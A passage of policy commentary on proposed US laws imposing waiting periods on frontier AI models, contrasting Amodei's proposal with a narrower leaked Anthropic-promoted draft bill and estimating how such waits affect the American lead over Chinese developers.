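National laws can also make a larger margin easier to keep, depending on their terms. The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose would apply to every US company at the frontier, so none would lose ground to another by observing it. Tech Trenches, working from a leaked copy, describes a much narrower draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress earlier. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to stop a model, and only if the model was in immediate danger of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A law like that adds almost nothing to anyone's margin, because it takes effect only when a disaster is already close.

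A US law also wouldn't require Chinese developers to wait. If they didn't, and each wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American companies by its full length, an American lead of six to 12 months would last two to six generations of models. The forecasts by Gould and Bostock and by Lifland suggest that each wait would delay American companies by much less than its full length, so the lead would last longer but the law would also provide less extra time for alignment.
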